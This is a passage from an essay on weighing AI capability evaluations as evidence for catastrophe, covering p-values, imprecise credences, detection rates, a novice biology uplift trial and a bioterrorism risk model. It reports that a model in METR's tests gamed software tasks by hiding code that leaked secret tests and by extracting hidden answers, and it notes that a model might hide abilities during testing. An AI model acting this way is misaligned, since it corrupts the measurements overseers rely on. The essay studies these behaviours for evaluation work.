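- Under the alternative, small p-values are more common, in roughly the pattern of the curves above.
- The trial reports the exact p-value. "Below 0.05" is a different piece of information, and a trial almost certain to detect a real effect could make it nearly 20 times as probable under the alternative.

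Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, found that the bound works well for many standard tests but can fail when samples are very small or when researchers have already screened their hypotheses. For example, an evaluator who runs a full uplift trial only after a promising pilot, and then leaves the pilot out of the analysis, may have stronger evidence than the bound allows. Even so, according to Sellke and colleagues, in the ordinary two-sided test with normally distributed data, a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is at most 3.7 times as probable under an alternative as under the null.

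The formula limits the size of an update but not its direction. If the only serious alternative is a very large effect, a p-value of 0.05 can be less probable under that alternative than under the null, and so favour the null. Sellke and colleagues admit that their calibration is biased against the null, and recommend it mainly for cases where nobody has a definite alternative in mind.

The bound also concerns uplift rather than catastrophe itself. Suppose a person thinks that real uplift has a probability of 0.9 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.5 if it isn't, and that the trial bears on catastrophe only by showing whether the uplift is real. A p-value of 0.05 then gives a Bayes factor for catastrophe of at most (0.9 × 2.46 + 0.1) / (0.5 × 2.46 + 0.5), or about 1.34, which would raise a 5% credence to at most 6.6%. She still has to supply both probabilities, but she doesn't have to decide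 how large the uplift would be.

### Imprecise credences

A person who ends up between 5.9% and 19.1% could pick a number in the middle or keep the whole range as her opinion. If she keeps the range, she has an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. She applies Bayes' rule to every probability in the set and treats a comparison as settled only if they all agree. After the pass, she can tell that the hypothesis is more probable than 5%, but not whether it is more probable than 10%.

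Supporters of imprecise probabilities think a single number often implies more knowledge than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks why someone's credence that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2010 that the problem is a lack of evidence, which better introspection would not fix. If an urn is known to hold fifty black marbles and fifty white ones, a credence of 0.5 in drawing black is right. If nobody knows the mixture, 0.5 implies knowledge that the person doesn't have. The online essay *Should you go with your best guess?* draws the practical consequence that people who allow such indeterminate beliefs may be clueless about how their decisions affect the long-term future.

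### Belief inertia

Someone who knows nothing about how likely a catastrophe is might naturally start with the widest possible range, every probability between 0 and 1, but evidence cannot change that range. Suppose a test result has a Bayes factor of 4.5, so it multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 4.5. Every probability in the range rises, but the range stays the same because a lower probability rises to take the place of each one. For example, about 18% becomes 50%, and about 0.2% becomes 1%. Even a Bayes factor of a million would leave the range unchanged.

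Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the statistician Peter Walley discussed a version of it in 1991. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* uses Joyce's example of a coin with an unknown bias. In one convenient family of priors, a person starts as if she had already seen α heads and β tails, so her credence in heads on the next toss is α / (α + β). After she sees y heads in n real tosses, it becomes (α + y) / (α + β + n).

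Suppose the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A member of the set with α and β both equal to 1 still has a credence of 0.5, now supported by a lot of evidence. But a member with α = 13,000 and β = 1,000 falls only from 0.93 to 0.90. Other members that the tosses move just as little end up at every other value between 0 and 1, so her range doesn't narrow at all.

Joyce accepted this result. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," he wrote, because learning requires some prior view about how evidence should change one's beliefs. That seems tolerable for an odd coin, but Vallinder argues that the inability to learn extends to nearly everything. If a rational person must include every assignment of probabilities that her evidence permits, as Joyce's motivation suggests, she will have a maximally wide credence in any claim that her evidence doesn't logically settle.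 No evaluation could then change her credence in an AI catastrophe.

A narrower starting range doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every member of the set starts with a credence in heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and the coin then lands heads 900 times in 1,000. A member with α = 9,200 and β = 10,000 moves only from 0.48 to 0.5. Vallinder proves that, whatever the evidence, for any value inside the starting range some member will hold that value after updating. He suggests limiting the ratio of α to β instead, but his proof seems to show that this would fail too, because the set would still include members with enormous values of both.

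Limiting how slowly the members can respond to evidence does help. If α + β must equal 10, in any split, the probability of heads on the next toss still starts out ranging from 0 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range shrinks to between 0.495 and 0.505. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues more generally that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. Vallinder mentions another remedy, which gives each member a weight that changes with the evidence.

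These repairs work, but the evidence doesn't determine whether α + β should be limited to 10 or 10,000. A person who imposes either limit goes beyond her evidence, which is what Joyce wanted to avoid. This is a strong objection to his argument for imprecise credences, but only a weak objection to using them, because a person with imprecise credences can still learn from a test if she has some limits on the likelihoods. For example, if her credence in catastrophe runs from 1% to 20%, a Bayes factor of 4.5 moves that range to 4.3% to 53%.

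Inertia may also be a problem for people who keep discovering new threat models. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that it could make a person's beliefs depend on whether she became aware of a possibility before or after receiving the evidence. Two people who know of the same routes to catastrophe and the same test results could then disagree only because one heard of a route before seeing the results and the other heard of it afterwards.

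### Dilation

Learning something can also widen an imprecise credence. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of this effect, called dilation, in 1993. It occurs when every possible result of an observation would extend the credence's range at both ends.

In the virology test with overlapping ranges, for example, the person starts at exactly 5%. A pass moves her to between 4.3% and 19.1%, and a failure moves her to between 0.7% and 6.6%. She therefore knows before seeing the result that her new range will include 5%. With the narrower ranges, she would still have gone from an exact figure to a range, but that range would have been entirely above 5% after a pass and entirely below it after a failure.

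In 2010, the philosopher Roger White attacked imprecise credences with the following case. A person has no idea whether some claim is true, but her friend knows. He paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin and it lands with the claim showing. What should her credence be that it landed heads?

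Let x be a credence in the claim. The claim shows if it is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability 0.5x, or if it is false and the coin landed tails, which has probability 0.5(1 − x). The total probability that the claim shows is 0.5, so the probability of heads given that it shows is 0.5x / 0.5, or x. If her credence in the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, her credence in heads now has the same range, even though she knows the coin is fair. If the denial were showing instead, the probability of heads would be 1 − x, which also ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

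Defenders of imprecise credences reply that dilation occurs only if the person's evidence leaves open some connection between the two events. The toss is independent of the claim but not of which side she sees. How strongly the toss is linked to the side she sees depends on x, which she doesn't know. On this view, the wider range correctly reflects that she has received evidence but doesn't know its bearing.

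The reply is convincing for capability tests, where people often learn a score long before they know how it bears on catastrophe, but it has a practical drawback. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. An official who would act only if P(H) exceeded 10% knows what to do at 5%, but not after the test widens that to a range of 4.3% to 19.1%. She would do better to study the safe futures to narrow her range for P(E|not-H) than to ignore the test.

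### Belief and Plausibility instead of P(doom)

People often call their probability of an AI catastrophe their P(doom). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes supplementing that number with two others from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. The first, belief, is the strength of the evidence for a claim. The second, plausibility, is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

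In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Her Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because she knows of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack a star. If she guesses from the sides she has seen, the probability is 1/3.

For AI, Lohn suggests three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (Belief in catastrophe), certainty that it won't, and ignorance. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two. A person who says 25% could therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with almost complete ignorance. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't. These questions are useful because,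 as Lohn shows, a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in their ignorance and their certainty that it won't happen.

Lohn's methods for combining evidence are less settled. Dempster's rule multiplies the entries in two triplets, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Yager's rule counts the contradictory share as ignorance instead. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If the remainder is belief that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives 0.042, less than a seventh as much.

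Lohn combines expert opinions, not test results, but the same arithmetic can take in a test. Suppose a pass on the virology test counts as [0.3, 0, 0.7], which is some evidence for catastrophe and none against. Under Dempster's rule, two people who both started at 25% react very differently:

| Starting triplet | Belief before | Belief after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
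| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.32 | 25% | 32% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.30 | 25% | 99% |

So a capability result can update even someone who starts out almost wholly ignorant. This is the reverse of belief inertia, but the update is too large, since one modest test should not move anyone from 25% to 99%. The probability rises that far because its formula leaves out ignorance, and almost all of this person's evidence now comes from the test. Belief is the better number to report here, though 0.30 is still high for a single pass.

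The 0.3 also needs to be justified, because choosing it amounts to choosing a Bayes factor. For the person with no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a Bayes factor of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. The range of Bayes factors from 1.2 to 4.5 would correspond to values from 0.17 to 0.78 in place of 0.3. Under Bayes' rule, she must lower her credence after a failure if she would raise it after a pass. Dempster's rule lets her treat a failure as pure ignorance, [0, 0, 1], which leaves her credence unchanged. If she does, testing can raise her credence but never lower it.

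Lohn explains that Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume independent sources. If the model passes a second virology test and the almost wholly ignorant person enters it as another [0.3, 0, 0.7], her Belief rises from 0.30 to 0.51. For sources that interpret the same evidence, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling. Pooling the two passes before combining them with her opinion would leave her Belief at 0.30, the same as after one test. Most pairs of biology tests overlap only partly, so she would have to judge how much they overlap before relying on either figure.

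## What a test result says about a capability

In the earlier examples, the person went straight from a pass on the virology test to a probability of catastrophe. The pass matters to her only as evidence of the model's skill, and tests measure skill imperfectly. It helps to treat the skill as a separate question, because evaluators can study how reliable a test is without taking a view about catastrophe.

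Let X be the claim that the model can solve practical virology problems as well as a working expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives X a credence of 0.4 before the test. Suppose also that the test detects X in 90% of models that have it and gives a false alarm, meaning a pass, for 10% of models that lack it. Out of 1,000 models about which she knew equally little, 400 would have X, and 360 of those would pass. Of the 600 without X, 60 would pass. A pass should therefore raise her credence to 360 in 420, or about 86%. The other 580 models would fail, including 40 with X, so a failure should lower her credence to about 7%.

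The 90% assumes that the evaluators got the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. Evaluators who write one hasty prompt and provide no tools might detect X only half the time. A failed test would then leave her probability at 200 in 740, or about 27%, nearly four times the figure for the well-run test.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Credence in X after a pass | Credence in X after a failure |
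|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 86% | 7% |
| 50% | 10% | 77% | 27% |
| 90% | 1% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 1% | 97% | 25% |

Weak elicitation makes a pass only slightly weaker evidence that the model has the capability, but it makes a failure much less reassuring. Reducing false alarms makes a pass nearly conclusive and hardly changes how much a failure reassures. If a developer reports only that its model failed, and she thinks detection rates of 90% and 50% are equally likely, she should use their average, 70%. After the failure, she should put the probability that the model has the capability at about 18%.

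### What the error rates depend on

A test for a capability has error rates only once the capability is defined exactly. A set of virology questions measures almost directly whether a model can answer such questions better than most virologists. As a test of whether the model can guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work, the same set could have a high false-alarm rate, because a model might know the answers and still be a poor guide. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a cybersecurity example in which a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard set. The model will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but its score may not predict how well it would do in real attacks, which aren't drawn from the set.

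X also needs a level. "The model can break into company networks" might mean that it succeeds once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time, and evaluators usually have only a handful of runs with which to tell the difference. If a model fails all of n independent runs, its true success rate could still be well above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which a string of n failures would have a probability of only 5%:

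(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n

Ten failures in ten runs put the bound at about 26% (the shortcut gives 30%), and a hundred failures in a hundred runs put it at about 3%. But if the true rate is at the bound, an attacker who tries as many times as the evaluators did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same arithmetic bounds the failure rate when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, in all twelve of its completed runs, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is about 22%.

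Sampling error directly affects the detection rate. Suppose X means succeeding on at least 10% of attempts, and evaluators record a pass if they see any success. With ten runs, they will detect a model that only just has X 65% of the time. They would need 29 runs to reach 95%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share a prompt and tools often fail for the same reason, in which case 30 runs may provide little more evidence than one.

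### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more training, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen its best performance. A model might also have most of the skills a task requires and pick up the missing one from material in its prompt.

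Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In its original tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. Project Naptime later gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of those vulnerabilities with one attempt at each and 100% with several. The first result was accurate for its setup but understated what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on scaffolding, but they called that prediction very uncertain.

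In terms of error rates, their argument is that false alarms are rare and nobody knows the detection rate. That supports the asymmetry in the table, but a failure should still lower anyone's credence in X as long as models with X pass more often than models without it. Further failures can lower it more. Suppose two teams each have a 50% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. A failure with the first team lowers a credence of 40% to about 27%, and a failure with the second lowers it to about 17%. If the second team uses the same tools and makes the same mistakes, the credence stays at 27%.

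Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about tests for misuse. An attacker can use only the abilities he manages to elicit from the model, so evaluators need to elicit more than he does, not find the model's full potential. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training or by training a copy specifically for the dangerous task. This works best against amateurs. Evaluators may elicit less than an intelligence service, whose abilities are classified, and they lose most of their advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. The argument also doesn't apply to a model acting on its own, which might hide abilities during the test or use ones that evaluators never found.

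In principle, tests can have a known and fairly high rate of detecting that an attacker with specified resources can get the model to do a task. Their rate of detecting that the model is capable of the task at all is much less certain. Predicting that the developer's next model won't be capable of it either also requires assuming that some weaker, measurable skill will appear first, and long enough before the capability for evaluators to notice. Barnett and Thiergart think the evidence for both assumptions is poor.

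### Detection rates for weaker and stronger models

The detection rate also depends on how far a model exceeds the level that counts as X, since a larger margin gives evaluators more chances to notice. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes this mathematically. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and uses a function r(y), the test sensitivity, to describe how well the available tests cover each level. Evaluators then report the highest level that any test detected as a lower bound on how dangerous the AI system is.

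Suppose the system's true level is above a threshold that a developer or government cares about. Bova and colleagues show that

probability of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ r(y) dy),

where the integral runs from the threshold to the system's true level. If the sensitivity has a constant value k, the probability is exp(−k × distance above the threshold).

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. The results are for a well-funded set of tests with a sensitivity of 2 and a weaker set with a sensitivity of 0.5. With the weaker set, evaluators have just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing by the time systems reach level 10. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%, and even the well-funded set has about a 10% chance of missing it. If the threshold is above the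 level where sensitivity drops, each set misses the crossing more than 80% of the time.

A failed test is good evidence that a model isn't far above the threshold, but poor evidence that it isn't just above it. With a sensitivity of 0.5, evaluators detect a system one unit above the threshold only 39% of the time. If the person with a 0.4 credence in X assumes that a model with X would be that strong, a failed test lowers her credence to 0.29. Evaluators detect a system five units above the threshold 92% of the time, so if she assumes that strength instead, a failed test lowers her credence to 0.05. X is a composite hypothesis that covers both cases, so its detection rate is an average that depends on how strong she thinks the model would be if it had X.

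Bova and colleagues used their simulations to study how evaluators should spend a limited budget. The estimate fell further and further behind the true level when evaluators spent everything on tests near the current frontier. Spending everything on tests of a distant threshold left evaluators unable to see systems approaching it. The researchers recommend a mix. They also expect competition between developers to shorten the time for testing, which would reduce the tests' sensitivity most at the highest levels of danger.

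The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured r(y) for real tests. Bova and colleagues found that pass rates on families of tasks in published evaluations don't translate into a sensitivity at each level of danger. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, including the assumption that any test above the system's true level automatically fails, so that false alarms never occur.

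### One model, three scores

False alarms do occur, and how often depends on the scoring rule. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026).

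By cheating, METR means that a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
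|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose X is the claim that the model can complete a 40-hour task half the time. METR's standard method gives a best estimate well below 40 hours, while either of the other methods gives one well above it. Counting cheating as failure can produce a miss, because the model may have been able to solve the task honestly, and counting it as success can produce a false alarm. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is nearly 900 times the lower end.

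Whether to count cheating as a success depends on the hypothesis. A stolen answer should not count when testing whether a model could do weeks of honest engineering. There is less reason to dismiss the cheating if the hypothesis is that a model could break out of a restricted computer system, since that skill includes finding and exploiting flaws in the environment.

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests mostly on evidence other than the test. METR also suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat.

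### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift is harder to measure than a model's own performance, because the result also depends on the people using it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in 2025. The participants had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory methods, and all of them received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 novices to a group with access to language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with access to the internet alone.

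The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through the trial. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone, without instruction from staff, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered the design before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

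The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes a fourfold reduction in the success rate and a more than twofold increase.

The trial was much less likely to detect an effect than its designers had intended. They had expected 18.8% of participants to succeed without models and 40.4% to succeed with them, a near tripling of the odds, and had recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

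These are detection rates, so the earlier arithmetic applies if a statistically significant result counts as a pass, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A person who started with 40% credence that models double the odds should have lowered it only to about 31% when no significant difference appeared. If she had instead hypothesized that models triple the odds, she should have lowered her credence to about 16%. With the planned 90% detection rate, she would have lowered it to 7%. The lack of a significant effect was therefore fairly good evidence against very large uplift but weak evidence against moderate uplift.

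Most participants failed the full sequence, so the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, after the fact. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models also tended to get further before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of that group had completed the step.

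### The trial against several hypotheses

The pooled estimate is a more informative summary than "no significant effect", but it isn't a likelihood. It is a posterior, which means that it already includes the mild prior assumptions in the researchers' model. It also allows for differences between tasks, because it predicts the effect on a similar task that wasn't in the trial. A rough likelihood is still possible. Uplift is a ratio, so it makes sense to work with its logarithm and treat the estimate as a normal curve, centred on the middle of the interval at ln 1.39, or 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.32. For an uplift of u, the relative likelihood is then

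exp(−(ln u − 0.33)² / (2 × 0.32²))

This is an approximation, and its results deserve about one significant figure. The table compares each hypothesis with no uplift.

| Hypothesis about a typical task | Likelihood relative to no uplift |
|---|---|
| No uplift | 1 |
| Success rate rises 1.4 times | 1.7 |
| Success rate doubles | 0.9 |
| Success rate triples | 0.1 |
| "Some uplift", spread over 1 to 2 times | 1.4 |
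| "Some uplift", spread over 1 to 3 times | 1.0 |
| "Some uplift", spread over 1 to 10 times | 0.5 |

No uplift and a doubling of a novice's chances fit the trial data about equally well, with a Bayes factor of only about 1.1 between them. The data favor a doubling over a tripling by a factor of about 9. The trial therefore can't settle whether the models were useless or doubled a novice's chances, but it should count heavily against the claim that they tripled them.

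In the last three rows, the person claims only that the models help and spreads her credence evenly over a range of uplifts on a log scale, so an uplift between 1 and 2 gets as much weight as one between 2 and 4. If the range stops at 2, the data favor "some uplift" over no uplift by a factor of about 1.4. If it runs to 10, they favor no uplift by a factor of about 2. Two people who saw the same data, stated the same hypothesis, "language models help novices", and started at 50% would therefore end at about 59% and 34% if their ranges stopped at 2 and 10.

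The wide version does badly because it assigns more than half of its probability to uplifts above 2.62, which the trial nearly rules out. The narrow version assigns all of its probability to values where the likelihood is reasonably high. No version of "some uplift" could have gained much, because the trial's result is only 1.7 times as likely under the best single value as under no uplift.

Centring the curve on the reported 1.42 instead changes the figures slightly. A doubling then fits as well as no uplift and better than a tripling by a factor of about 8. Compared with no uplift, the narrow version of "some uplift" fits better by a factor of 1.5, and the wide version fits worse by a factor of 1.8. The choice of summary matters more. The main endpoint alone favours no uplift over a doubling by a factor of about 2.6, if each hypothesis is assigned the underlying success rate at which it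 best fits the data. The researchers chose that endpoint in advance, so there is little reason to suspect they picked it for a flattering result, but it rests on only nine successes.

Some people had stated much more precise hypotheses before the result was known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with language models. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants with language models should have succeeded, but four did. That result is about 33,000 times more probable if their success rate was 12%, the forecast for the internet-only group, than if it was 27%.

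The superforecasters were closer, with medians of 8% and 16%, but their forecast still loses by a factor of about 48 to the hypothesis that the rate was 8% in both groups. Both forecasts describe roughly a doubling, which lost by a factor of only 2.6 when the underlying success rate was left open. They did worse because they also specified success rates, which were too high. The factor of 33,000 applies to the exact pair of percentages and not to anyone's full view, because the median hides the spread of opinion and individual forecasters were presumably unsure of their own numbers. Parry and colleagues found that the virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were furthest from the result, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

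### Other tasks, users and models

A different choice of task produced a very different uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer, with or without language models. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one coding task, the mean score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. But on a benchmark of long-form virology questions, novices scored 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them, which the researchers regard as statistically similar.

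The bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the laboratory trial's transcripts may have done more harm than the original scoring of one planning step suggested. That scoring counted 56 people with language models as having got the step right. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, and only some of those options were correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked notebooks to see which options people had used, they found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%. This is an upper estimate, because participants who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway, but it weakens the case that a lack of manual skill would have stopped most novices regardless of the models' advice.

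The trial also measured the users' ability to elicit good answers. Some participants barely used the models, and 40% of those who had access never uploaded an image. One of the people who ran the trial warns in a February post (METR, 2026) that such trials may underestimate what the models could do in the real world, where people have longer to learn and other developers build better tools around the models. The concern is fair, although participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. The users' limitations belong in the measurement if the hypothesis is about ordinary novices with a few hours of training, but they lower the detection rate if it is about determined attackers with months to practise.

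Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and METR's February post suggests running new trials about every six months. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of the language-model group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models. In a group of 77, that is about five people, one more than in 2025, so another trial of the same size could not show whether their forecast was right. The 2026 models give better advice, which is a reason to expect a larger effect. To detect a small effect, Active Site would need either many more participants or tasks that more of them can finish.

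## From a capability to a catastrophe

A pass on the virology test raises the person's credence in X, the claim that the model has expert-level skill in practical virology, from 40% to 86%, and a failure lowers it to 7%. To get a probability of catastrophe, she also has to judge how likely a catastrophe is if the model has the skill and how likely it is if it doesn't.

### The chain formula

Call the catastrophe C and the test result E. A catastrophe can happen with X or without it, so

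P(C|E) = P(C|X) × P(X|E) + P(C|not-X) × P(not-X|E)

This holds when the test bears on C only through X, so that if she already knew whether the model had the skill, learning the score would not change her credence in C. The test's error rates and her starting credence in X determine P(X|E). P(C|X) and P(C|not-X) come from a threat model, and a more reliable test would not improve either estimate.

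Suppose C is an epidemic that amateurs cause with this model's help, and they cannot cause it unless the model has X. Then P(C|not-X) is zero. Suppose also that P(C|X) is 5%, an invented number. Before the test, her credence in C is 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. A pass raises it to about 4.3%, and a failure lowers it to about 0.3%. Even if she became certain of X, her credence in C would rise only to 5%.

When C requires X, the formula simplifies to

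P(C|E) / P(C) = P(X|E) / P(X)

Her credence in C changes by the same proportion as her credence in X, whatever the value of P(C|X). Someone who put P(C|X) at 0.05% would go from 0.02% to about 0.043% after a pass. Both people slightly more than double their estimates, even though they disagree about how large the risk is. They need a value for P(C|X) only to decide whether the doubled risk is large enough to act on.

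Under the simplified formula, no result can multiply the credence in C by more than 1/P(X), because P(X|E) cannot exceed 1. For someone who starts with P(X) at 40%, the limit is 2.5. The table keeps P(C|X) at 5% and uses the same test, with its 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate.

| Credence in X before the test | Credence in C before | After a pass | After a failure | If certain of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
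| 5% | 0.25% | 1.6% | 0.03% | 5% |
| 40% | 2% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 4.97% | 3.4% | 5% |

A person who already gives X a 95% probability can raise her credence in C by only about a twentieth, from 4.75% to 5%, however impressive the result. She may therefore be consistent even if her estimate hardly moves after a striking score. A failure would change her estimate more than a pass, because she expected it less.

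Everyone in the table would end at 5% if they became certain of X, so a good enough test could settle their disagreement. But two people who put P(C|X) at 5% and 0.05% would stay a factor of 100 apart after any test of X, and only evidence about the later steps could bring them together.

### Routes that do not need the capability

Now suppose the person widens C to include other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which add 3 percentage points to her credence whether or not this model has X. Ignoring the small chance that two routes both lead to a catastrophe, her starting credence in C is now 5%, P(C|X) is 8%, and P(C|not-X) is 3%.

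| Result | One route, which needs X | With a separate 3-point route |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2% | 5% |
| Pass | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Failure | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Certain that X is false | 0% | 3% |

A failure removed more than four-fifths of her concern when there was only one route, but it removes a third once the second is included, and even a perfect test could not lower her credence below 3%. A pass also has less effect, multiplying her credence by about 1.5 instead of 2.1. The test still moves her credence by the same number of percentage points as before, because all of the change comes from the route that needs X.

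The separate route can lead to the same kind of catastrophe through a later model, since a successor may have X even if this model lacks it. If a person's hypothesis covers the next ten years, her P(C|not-X) has to include the risk from every model released in that time. A model's failure on the evaluation today can therefore reassure her much only about the months before the next release.

The condition behind the formula can also fail. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on software tasks is evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its skill, so it may bear on a loss of human control other than through X. A developer may respond to a pass by adding safeguards, which lowers P(C|X). A model that scores far above the pass mark probably has abilities beyond X. Dividing X into levels and judging the probability of C at each can address this last problem. The other two need extra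 links in the chain, one for the model's behaviour and one for the developer's response.

### A threat model for lone attackers

The 5% for P(C|X) was invented. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), who works at the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, tried to derive such a figure from evidence. The event in his risk model is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, after a deliberate release by one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation.

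Righetti multiplies five quantities to get the annual probability of the epidemic, then multiplies by a sixth to get expected deaths. He estimates most of these quantities separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, STEM graduates, and everyone else.

| Quantity | Evidence, in Righetti's judgement | AI capability that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the relevant education and money | High | None in the main scenarios |
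| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | Low | Laboratory coaching |
| Share who would get past obstacles outside the laboratory | Medium | Operational planning |
| Share who would try in a given year | Low | None directly |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Low | Help in identifying dangerous viruses |
| Deaths if it does | High | Help in identifying dangerous viruses |

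He then specifies two evaluation results that would change the inputs. The first is a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of STEM graduates who complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. The second is a trial in which graduates use AI to write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores as satisfactory. Here X means that AI systems have crossed both thresholds.

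| Estimate, with 90% range | Without X | With X, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual probability of the epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | About 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' median annual probability | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

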